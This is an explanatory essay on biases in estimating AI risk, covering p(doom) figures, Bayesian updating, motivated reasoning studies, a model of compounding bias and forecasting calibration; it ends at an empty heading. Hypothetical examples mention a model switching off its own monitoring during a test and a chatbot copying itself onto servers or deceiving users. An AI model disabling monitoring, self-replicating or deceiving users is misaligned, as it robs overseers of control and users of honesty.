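# Techniques for debiasing one's own judgments about AI risk

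## What can bias a person's estimate of the risk from AI?

Debiasing is any procedure for reducing systematic errors of judgment, which are errors that tend to go in the same direction. Psychologists have mostly studied these errors on questions with known answers. People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a harder task, because they must judge how likely AI is to cause events that have never happened, and many of them have a salary, a reputation or a circle of friends that depends on the answer.

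The best-known of these judgments is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Strictly, that means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but people often use the term more loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

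### How far the estimates spread

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from close to zero to near certainty. Axios quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who puts it at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom from AI is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and adds that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

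Estimates of extinction risk from AI reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger also called current risks low, so his figure concerns systems that do not exist yet. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

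Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. On a similar question, the institute's ensemble of AI models estimated 6% by 2050.

These people are not all answering the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the panel's event as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. Hubinger's event is extinction, which would almost certainly meet that definition too. Anyone who shares his estimate must therefore give the panel's event at least a 10% chance by 2036, compared with the panel's 2% by 2050, so the disagreement is real and larger than it looks. Amodei's 25% can't be compared in this way because he named neither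 an event nor a date. The institute nevertheless describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

Estimates of AI risk can differ greatly depending on how people define the outcome. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. Another group of experts gave 0.3% by 2030, which is compatible with the MIT result only if "catastrophic" covers much smaller harms in the MIT survey, or if the two groups see the world very differently. Estimates also depend on how fast people assume AI will progress. The median expert on the institute's panel gave 1% by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Bias can explain only the disagreement that remains once people are estimating the same event, by the same date, under the same scenario.

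### Credence, odds and evidence

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. The odds are that probability divided by its complement, so a credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then fits on one line:

updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

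Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will lose control of a powerful AI system by 2040. A laboratory then reports that one of its models switched off its own monitoring during a test. The researcher thinks such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so she multiplies the odds by three, from 0.25 to 0.75. Probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so her new estimate is 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

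Bias can enter through the starting credence, the choice of which reports to read, or the likelihood ratio. Errors in the ratio are easy to miss because each one can look reasonable on its own, but they compound. For example, a researcher with a credence of 20% might read five reports that are no evidence either way. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the credence should stay at 20%. If a wish or fear leads the researcher to treat each ratio as 1.5, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the credence rises to 65%. A colleague with an equally strong bias in the other direction, who divides the odds by 1.5 each time, ends at 3%.

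### Three biases that look alike

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by what a person wants to be true. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* describes its core as a double standard, in which people readily accept information that suits their attitudes and examine unwelcome information more critically. The opposite motive is wanting to get the right answer, whatever it is, but good intentions do not seem to be enough. *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, a study of attitudes to legal precedent, notes that these biases work mostly outside awareness and persist when people are encouraged to be objective.

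A financial stake can lead a person to check unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Suppose an engineer's shares will be worth a great deal if a new model goes on sale, and she gets two safety reports on it. She accepts the reassuring one after reading the summary but searches the appendix of the alarming one for mistakes. The mistakes she finds may be real, but her judgment is biased because she never looked for any in the reassuring report.

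Confirmation bias is favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. *Motivated explanation* describes how it can arise even around a hypothesis that a person is merely considering. People may hear the question "is this true?" as "are there any good reasons to believe it?" and go looking for reasons. Or they may plan to check the case for the hypothesis first and the case against it second, but find the first so convincing that they never get to the second. For example, a student checking whether a chatbot deceives its users, who would be equally content with either answer, may still search the transcripts for deception, collect a dozen suspicious remarks and never count the equally odd remarks that were harmless.

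A person's wishes and their search for evidence can bias them in opposite directions. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe, and would be delighted to be wrong, may still read only alarming news and remember only the alarming parts.

Judging evidence by what one already believes is also not always a mistake. *Reasoning about climate change* points out that when a source may be unreliable, it can be rational to conclude from a surprising report that the source is wrong. If an anonymous account claims that a small chatbot has copied itself onto thousands of servers, the claim is most likely false, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Doubting the report is a sign of motivated reasoning if the same reader would have believed an equally surprising report, from an equally obscure account, that pointed the other way.

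The bias blind spot is the tendency to judge oneself less biased than other people. *Call it a conspiracy* summarises research in which the average person considers themselves more rational than average. An engineer with shares in an AI company may rightly point out that safety researchers live on money from donors who fear AI, but overlook how the shares could bias their own estimate of the risk. A safety researcher may likewise notice the engineer's financial interest and overlook their own. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) recounts an experiment in which researchers showed partisans a video on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that was meant to be neutral, and each side said it favoured the other.

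### Pulls towards alarm and towards reassurance

A former believer in AI risk, skilled in mathematics and computer science, has described the appeal of having a mission. The writer's skills already brought money, enjoyment and respect, but not cosmic significance. A threat to humanity's whole future that those skills might help avert would have supplied it. The writer concluded that most of the belief had come from this wish for significance, from language that makes software sound like a person, and from the habit of stating probabilities as percentages, which makes a truly tiny number feel absurd. The writer gave up both the belief and the plan to work on AI safety.

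Group loyalty can also bias an estimate upward. A person whose friends and job come from a community that worries about AI would lose standing there by ceasing to worry. Concern for reputation can have the same effect on someone who has spent ten years issuing warnings. Both pressures can also bias an estimate downward, because some communities dismiss the danger, and people who have publicly mocked it would be just as embarrassed to change their minds.

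Salary, equity, enjoyment of the work and dread of the conclusion can all lead a person to underestimate the risk from AI. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" to keep doing work he loved. He could not face the thought that the work might do harm, and told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. In an earlier essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he observes that when future risks are so unclear, a group of developers can easily convince itself that it will solve the safety problem.

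Both confessions deserve some caution, because each writer uses bias to explain the belief they gave up but not the one they hold now. The bias blind spot would produce this pattern in a person looking back at a former self.

Financial incentives can also encourage alarm. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's statement for a publicity blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions the same cynical interpretation, that AI companies gain by talking up how powerful their product is. An employee could therefore have financial reasons both to sound alarmed in public and to feel calm in private.

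*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views on AI risk varied with their jobs. They rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. These differences could reflect jobs shaping beliefs or beliefs shaping the choice of job, and the survey cannot separate the two. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

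Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk reflects unfamiliarity more than disagreement, an explanation that has little to do with motives. The answers fell into two clusters, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent, and the first group knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The evidence that unfamiliarity explains scepticism is thin. The correlation between knowing this concept and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It could also arise because worried people read more about the risks. Field also had participants read a short passage, for most of them a warning about AI or technology,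 and their views barely changed. A single excerpt is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics lack only information.

### Why a motive does not refute a belief

There are so many possible motives that a critic can find one behind any estimate. If Hubinger had said 0.1%, the same people could have pointed to his shares. Slate Star Codex makes this argument about bias in general, and adds that people see biases that hurt their own side as serious and those that help it as trivial. The people closest to a question may be both the most biased and the best informed. Bengio urges researchers to leave the AI companies but grants that they have far more information there than the public does.

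A speaker's motive for claiming that AI risk is high can make the claim uninformative, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a speaker would say the risk is high whether or not it is. The statement is then equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, it should not change a listener's odds. Lowering those odds would take evidence that is more probable if the risk is low. Any arguments the speaker gives still need to be judged on their merits.

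The former believer went much further and, after noticing a motive, tentatively put the chance that AI safety work is effective below 10⁻⁵⁰. Getting there from a credence of 1% takes the equivalent of 48 independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as probable if the work is useless as if it is effective. Discovering one's own wish for significance doesn't provide even one such piece of evidence.

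Slate Star Codex accepts accusations of bias in some cases, such as when they bring surprising information, like a drug company having run the trial of its own drug, or when a less biased source exists. In a debate about AI, an undisclosed shareholding would qualify. Working for an AI company usually would not, since it is rarely surprising and few informed people have no stake. The essay is more favorable to suspecting oneself of bias. People know their own histories, have little reason to invent charges against themselves, and can respond by seeking out information they have been avoiding. Trying to find the bias by introspection helps less, since a belief that comes from a wish feels the same as any other.

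### No second try

In most fields, experience eventually corrects people's biased judgments. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with experts' vague forecasts by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This method fails for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

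Years without a disaster also provide very little evidence about the risk. Suppose one person gives extinction within a decade a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The first person therefore gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%, so surviving the decade would favour the second estimate by a likelihood ratio of 1.1. An observer who began undecided between the two should move from 50% to about 52% confidence in the second. Both people could go on feeling vindicated, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

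Smaller harms do give people feedback on their estimates. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the general public gave 35%. The estimates are far enough apart that what happens will be evidence for one over the other, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from losses on this scale.

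## How strong is motivated reasoning, and are experts spared?

Events will correct a biased estimate of AI risk slowly, if at all, so the size of the initial bias matters. Psychologists have measured bias in how people choose, judge and remember what they read. Their participants were mostly students or members of the public, and the topics were mostly politics, health and personal decisions. None of the experiments below tested people who study AI risk, so applying the results to them takes some guesswork.

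### Choosing what to read

In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then pick articles from a list in which half the titles support their view and half oppose it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. People were almost twice as likely to choose agreeable information as disagreeable (an odds ratio of 1.92). Describing the same result, Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

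The preference for agreeable information varies considerably in strength. Psychologists often express an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The preference had a d of 0.36 overall, but 0.51 on questions tied to people's values, such as abortion, and 0.24 on other questions. It was also stronger among people who had committed themselves to a view, for example by defending it to an audience. Many people whose estimates of AI risk appear in the news have done this, so the higher figures probably describe them better.

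Participants with a personal stake in the outcome were no more balanced in their choice of material than the rest (0.39 against 0.35). But people preferred opposing material when it was more useful than agreeable material for the task at hand, such as preparing for a debate (d = −0.39). That figure comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis. Still, it suggests that a safety researcher who has to answer a sceptic in public next week will read more opposing material than one who has only resolved to be open-minded.

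### Judging what one has read

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 introductory politics students. The students rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, which were equally strong on average across the whole sample. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and be as objective as possible, and warned them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

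Students with strong opinions still tended to rate the arguments for their own side as stronger. The bias was most consistent among the third of students who knew most about politics. In that group, initial opinions accounted for a third to a half of the variation in ratings. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions also spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When students in the second experiment listed their thoughts about each argument, their thoughts about opposing arguments were almost entirely criticisms.

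After rating the balanced set of arguments for and against affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of students held views about 27% more extreme than before, while students with weak opinions barely changed theirs. In a separate task, students could open eight of 16 arguments and knew which organisation each one came from. Knowledgeable students chose arguments from like-minded sources 70% to 75% of the time.

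The groups that Taber and Lodge compared were small, often about 20 students each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the basic effect has much broader support. Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled experiments on partisan bias, the tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits one's political side, and found an average correlation of about 0.25, equivalent to a d of 0.5. Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, estimates that this usually amounts to a difference of 8% to 16% in ratings, such as 4 points instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Herd is an AI alignment researcher who previously studied bias among intelligence analysts for a US government research programme.

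### Remembering it

The bias is weakest in memory. Hart and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found an effect size of d = 0.23, and flawed methods in the older studies inflated that figure. Some of the studies Herd looked at found that people recalled arguments they agreed with up to about 10% better, while others found no difference or better recall of arguments they disagreed with.

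Most of these tests prompt people to recall arguments they saw earlier in the experiment, so they are weak evidence about which arguments come to mind unprompted when someone thinks a question through. The thoughts that Taber and Lodge's students listed are better evidence on that, and they were heavily one-sided. Herd also suspects that people remember the most irritating arguments against their position more readily than the best ones. If so, a researcher may recall a silly social media post from the opposing camp and forget its most careful paper.

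### The same behaviour without a motive

These results do not prove that wishes are doing the work, because doubting a surprising report can be rational.

Suppose a paper reports that a new safety technique works. Two readers agree that there is a 50% chance the paper is sound, in which case its result is correct, and a 50% chance it is worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. Before reading it, the optimist thought the technique was 80% likely to work and the pessimist thought it was 20% likely. For the optimist, the chance that the paper is sound and reports success is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance that it is worthless and reports success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the optimist should think the paper is sound with probability 0.40 / 0.65, or 62%. The same calculation for the pessimist gives 0.10 / 0.35, or 29%. Neither reader has a stake in the answer, but a psychologist who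 saw only their ratings of the paper would record a large bias.

The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this point in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). Many studies use only a rough indicator of people's motives, such as the party they support, and do not measure their starting beliefs. According to Herd's summary of the proof, in any such study a person with no motives but different starting beliefs could end up with exactly the same beliefs as a motivated person. Recruiting more participants does not solve this problem. Researchers have to measure starting beliefs or make sure that they do not differ between groups.

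Some findings are harder than others to explain without a motive. In the example, reading the paper raises the optimist's credence in the technique from 80% to 92% and the pessimist's from 20% to 43%. An equally credible paper with the opposite result would return both to where they started. Balanced evidence should therefore leave them as far apart as before, but Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students moved further apart. A more elaborate set of starting beliefs could also explain this without a motive, though Herd notes that such explanations sometimes need strong assumptions.

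Unmotivated bias is also harmful. Taber and Lodge accept that giving weight to a carefully formed opinion can be reasonable, but someone who filters all new evidence through that opinion cannot learn from the world. Herd adds that starting beliefs often depend on which arguments and people someone happened to meet first. Two AI researchers could therefore disagree for decades even if each reasons flawlessly from what their first mentors taught them.

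### Experiments that isolate the wish

A few experiments do separate wishes from beliefs. One uses a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 3 and 8. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. The correct choices are the A, which might hide an even number, and the 8, which might hide a vowel. In a meta-analysis of 228 experiments that Herd cites, only about a quarter of participants turned over the card corresponding to the 8.

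Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked participants to test unwelcome rules of this kind. Some, misled by the experimenters, tested a rule implying that they might die early, and others tested a rule that supported a negative stereotype about them. About 50% of these participants searched properly for disconfirming evidence, compared with about 15% of people whose rule was not threatening. People evidently can look for counterexamples but do so far more often when they hope to find one. A developer might want to test the claim that every model that passes a safety audit behaves well after release. People tend to overlook the models that misbehaved, any of which may have passed the audit, and a developer who hopes the claim is true is less likely to check them.

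Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured people's starting beliefs directly, to separate their effect from that of preferences. People rated the methods of scientific studies much lower when the results went against their politics and beliefs than when they did not know the results, and preferences had an effect separate from that of prior beliefs. In a 2026 experiment, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave people a personality test and then told them, falsely, that their personality matched the national character of a randomly chosen country. Even this weak loyalty produced a small but statistically significant bias in how they judged information. Because the countries were assigned at random, differences in starting beliefs cannot explain the bias.

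What people want to be true may even outweigh what they already believe. *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, a study of how people look for health information, found that people led to fear for their health sought out reassuring information. The researchers tentatively conclude that people did so even when the information contradicted their earlier beliefs. If that is right, some people who believe AI is dangerous will be drawn to arguments that it is not.

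Herd concludes that motives cause a good part of the measured bias, but not all of it. He adds that the direct evidence is limited because researchers only recently recognised the flaw in the older designs. He also says that his own theory of how the brain learns from reward influenced his conclusion.

### Does knowledge protect?

Taber and Lodge's results suggest that knowledge makes people more biased, because it helps them counter arguments they dislike. Dan Kahan and colleagues made a similar claim about skill with numbers, known as "motivated numeracy". They asked people to interpret a table of results, presented to some as a trial of a skin cream and to others as a study of gun control. Numerate people did better with the skin cream, but on gun control they used their skill mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The claim attracted a lot of attention because it implied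 that education could deepen political disputes. Herd reports that later studies have failed to replicate the finding, but have not shown that intelligence, subject knowledge or skill usually reduces bias either.

Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, reached much the same conclusion with a new method. They asked German adults whether each of 20 factual statements about climate, energy, migration and crime was true. For some statements the correct answer suits the political left, such as the true statement that the Arctic's summer ice was about a third larger in 1980 than today. For others it suits the right, such as the true statement that making an electric car takes more energy than making a conventional one. Both sets also included false statements, so a person could not score well by agreeing with everything.

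The researchers measure bias as the gap between a person's accuracy on the two sets. They convert each share of correct answers into a z-score, its position on a normal curve, and subtract the left-leaning score from the right-leaning one. Someone who gets 80% of the right-leaning set and 60% of the left-leaning set correct scores 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, a bias to the right. Anyone equally accurate on both sets scores zero, however little they know.

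In the main study of 1,359 people, the size of this bias was almost unrelated to knowledge. Its correlation was 0.15 with political knowledge, 0.01 with education and −0.09 with the ability to tell true statements from false ones. The correlation with political knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation, and better-informed people were, if anything, slightly more biased. The tests of knowledge and accuracy were fairly unreliable, which tends to shrink correlations, so the true links may be somewhat stronger. Stolp and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot identify the cause of the bias. For example, a person who reads mostly left-wing newspapers would know more of the facts that suit the left, even without any wish to believe them.

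None of this shows that expertise in AI is useless for judging AI risk. Stolp and colleagues tested familiarity with current affairs using ten multiple-choice questions, which is very different from testing expertise built over years of research. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who began with opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it can be trusted when the field has stable patterns and the expert has had enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, while long-range political forecasting does not. An engineer who trains AI models gets quick feedback about which training methods work, so their judgment on that question deserves trust. Nobody gets such feedback about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so on this question expertise offers better information but little protection against bias.

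### How small biases could add up

The biases at each stage are modest, but they can compound. No experiment has followed someone forming an opinion over months or years, so Herd built a rough model of the total. He treats each bias as a false likelihood ratio. One of his imaginary thinkers looks at evidence from all sides but is attached to a preferred way of framing the question and pays little attention to motives. Herd calls this profile "careful evidence selection" and describes it as a caricature of an average scientist. Its factors are:

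- 1.25 for choosing how to frame the question
- 1.10 for selecting evidence
- 1.12 for judging evidence
- 1.10 for remembering evidence

The factors for the four biases multiply to 1.69. Herd then counts the same biases again, because people also rely on others they trust, who have themselves chosen and judged evidence in a biased way. This gives 1.69 × 1.69, or 2.86, which he reduces to 2.30 because the biases will not always point in the same direction. Someone whose credence should be 50% (odds of 1) ends up with odds of 2.30, or about 70%.

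The table shows his four profiles, and what each factor does to a person who should be at 50% or at 5%.

| Profile in Herd's model | Total factor | Adjusted factor | 50% becomes | 5% with an upward bias | 5% with a downward bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful debiaser | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58% | 7% | 4% |
| Careful evidence selection | 2.86 | 2.30 | 70% | 11% | 2% |
| Typical thinker | 9.01 | 6.60 | 87% | 26% | 0.8% |
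| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 63.50 | 44.70 | 98% | 70% | 0.1% |

If a researcher's evidence supports a 5% credence in an AI catastrophe, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. An upward bias that multiplies the odds by 2.30 raises them to 0.121, a probability of about 11%. A downward bias that divides them by 2.30 lowers them to 0.023, or about 2%. Two conscientious researchers with the same evidence could therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of about five.

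Only some of the inputs come from measurements. The 1.12 for judging evidence is the midpoint of the 8% to 16% range that Herd drew from the experiments, and the 1.10 for memory comes from tests of prompted recall. The typical thinker's 1.9 for selecting evidence is Hart and colleagues' odds ratio, but the careful thinker's 1.10 is a guess about how well people can correct themselves. Herd calls the 1.25 for framing a "pure wild guess", though framing may matter a great deal. Joe Carlsmith reached about 5% and Nate Soares over 90% after dividing the question of AI catastrophe into steps differently. The second set of four factors is also a guess. Using only the two measurement-based inputs, the careful thinker's factor falls to 1.12 × 1.10 = 1.23, which turns 50% into 55% and 5% into 6%.

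Even the measured inputs do not translate directly into likelihood ratios. Rating an argument 12% higher is not the same as treating it as 1.12 times stronger evidence. The effect of one-sided reading also depends on how much a person reads. Suppose each article carries a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for or against a claim, and someone reads twice as many articles for the claim as against it, without allowing for the imbalance. After six articles, four for and two against, their odds are too high by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44. After thirty, the factor is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. The factor would grow more slowly with real articles, because they repeat one another, but a single factor of 1.9 still cannot be right for both light and heavy readers.

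The adjustment from 2.86 to 2.30 is also ad hoc. Herd guesses that the biases have a correlation of 0.7, and says that he multiplies the total by this number. That would give 2.0. The figures in his table fit a different formula, which keeps 70% of the amount by which the factor exceeds 1:

1 + 0.7 × (2.86 − 1) = 2.30

Neither formula follows from what a correlation means. With a correlation of zero, the second would give a factor of exactly 1, meaning no net bias, but eight unrelated biases of these sizes would typically leave the odds wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. For the careful thinker, the choice of formula hardly matters, since any reasonable method gives a factor between about 2 and 2.5. It matters more for the person in an echo chamber. Applying the 0.7 to the logarithm of the factor, a natural choice for quantities that multiply, would give 18 instead of 44.7.

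Herd says that his estimates are highly uncertain and invites readers to replace them with their own. His main claim, that small biases at several stages can add up to a large one, holds despite the problems with the numbers as long as most of the biases point the same way. The model doesn't show which way that is. A researcher at 5% who divides her odds by 2.3 to correct for alarmism will make her estimate worse if her real bias is towards reassurance. One way to look for the direction is to notice, as Herd advises, which arguments feel unpleasant. Until she knows the direction, she has reason under the model to treat her 5% as a range from about 2% to 11%.

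Bias of this size would explain only part of the public disagreement. Moving from 5% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% would require multiplying the odds by about 190,000, a factor thousands of times larger than the one for Herd's echo chamber. Either people at such extremes start from very different assumptions, or the model lacks something important. Herd acknowledges that the model omits people's tendency to adopt one another's estimates and then count the resulting agreement as further evidence. He suspects that for non-experts this could matter more than all the other biases combined.

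## Does training in probability and calibration help?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so people can only practise forecasting on other uncertain things, by putting probabilities on them and then checking how often they were right. Psychologists have run large randomised trials of such training, mostly using questions about world politics.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

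Suppose an AI researcher makes ten forecasts in January and checks them in December.

| Forecast for the year | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain lab releases a new flagship model | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The model beats its predecessor at coding | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The lab publishes a safety report with it | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Parliament passes the AI bill before it | 80% | No | 0.64 |
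| Two governments sign a treaty on AI testing | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| The lab's chief executive resigns | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Two leading labs merge | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A court orders a lab to withdraw a model | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A lab cuts its prices by half | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A lab cancels a planned data centre | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 2.20, so her Brier score is 0.22, only slightly better than saying 50% every time. A standard formula shows where the score comes from:

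Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

Calibration here is an error term, so lower is better. Three of the five events she put at 80% happened, which is 60%, and the squared gap between 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.04. One of the five events she put at 20% happened, so the gap there is zero. Each group holds half her forecasts, so the calibration term is the average of 0.04 and 0, which is 0.02.

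Resolution measures how well she separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, and higher is better. Four of the ten events (40%) happened. The share was 60% in one group and 20% in the other, each 20 points from the overall share, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Variability depends only on the events and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

A colleague who gave all ten events a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse score, 0.24, because she would not have told the events apart. A person can therefore be well calibrated and know little. Good calibration does keep people from overstating what they know. If the researcher had said 60% wherever she said 80%, her score would have improved to 0.20.

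Lower scores are better under this rule, and exaggerating worsens the score a forecaster can expect. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

Ten forecasts are far too few to judge someone's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who makes five 80% forecasts will see three or fewer come true about 26% of the time. With 100 such forecasts, the number that come true will typically be within about four of the expected 80, so 60 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

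### A calibration exercise

The simplest exercise uses questions whose answers already exist, so feedback takes minutes instead of months.

1. Collect 50 to 100 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine.
2. Choose an answer to each and write down a confidence between 50%, a pure guess, and 100%.
3. Check the answers, then group them by confidence: everything around 60%, everything around 70%, and so on.
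4. Work out the share of correct answers in each group and compare it with the stated confidence.
5. Adjust, and repeat with new questions. Someone who is right on 70% of the answers she was 90% sure of should say 90% less often.

The same procedure works for forecasts, but the answers take longer to arrive. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) cite several older studies in which this kind of feedback improved both calibration and resolution. They also note that just telling people about their biases is the cheapest approach and, on the evidence, the least effective.

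### The Good Judgment Project

The largest trials took place in forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. One of the five university-based teams that competed, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its volunteers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), and Chang and colleagues cover all four.

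The questions had clear answers and deadlines, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their forecasts at any time. The researchers randomly assigned people to training or no training, and the training took at most an hour.

The lessons explained base rates (how often events of a given kind happen), the difference between calibration and resolution, and common errors such as overconfidence and confirmation bias. By the third year the researchers had arranged the advice into ten rules with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

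- CHAMPS covers probability: use comparison classes, hunt for the right information, adjust forecasts when appropriate, use mathematical and statistical models, do a post-mortem on finished forecasts, and select the right questions to answer.
- KNOW covers politics: know the power players and what they want, know the norms of institutions, take other perspectives into account, and allow for wildcards.

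Trained volunteers did better in every year. The scores below use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. For yes/no questions, it gives scores twice as high as the scale in the ten-forecast example.

| Year | Untrained | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6% to 11%, although their own figure for the second year is 12%. Halving the first-year scores gives 0.21 for the untrained volunteers and 0.19 for the trained ones. A perfectly calibrated person who can only say 70% or 30% expects a score of 0.21, and one who can go as far as about 75% or 25% expects 0.19. The training improved scores by roughly that much, which is modest for any one forecast, but it took only an hour. In the fourth year the trained volunteers spent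 slightly less time forecasting than the untrained ones, 3.7 hours a week against 4.1, so they did not simply work harder.

Training reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. In the first two years, forecasts of 100% had the worst results. When volunteers made them early in a question's life, the forecasts were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% near the deadline. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update. People who are certain about what AI will be like decades from now might bear in mind that these volunteers were wrong about three times in ten when they were certain about events a few months away.

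Experience alone did little to improve scores. In the second year, untrained people who had taken part before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. People who revised their forecasts more often scored better in all four years, though they may also have been more diligent.

In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained volunteers to tick which of the ten rules they had used in explaining each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases, had a statistically significant link to better accuracy. Chang and colleagues illustrate it with the 2002 claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East. These figures don't settle whether Iraq had them, but there is no record that the analysts ever compared their near-certainty with the figures.

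Doing post-mortems and considering other perspectives were both associated with worse scores. People usually do a post-mortem after a bad forecast, which explains that link, and they may look for other perspectives mainly when a question already puzzles them. The volunteers also chose their own reasoning, so those who used comparison classes of past cases may simply have been better forecasters. The trials show that the training works as a whole, but not which part of it is responsible.

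### Single sessions against bias

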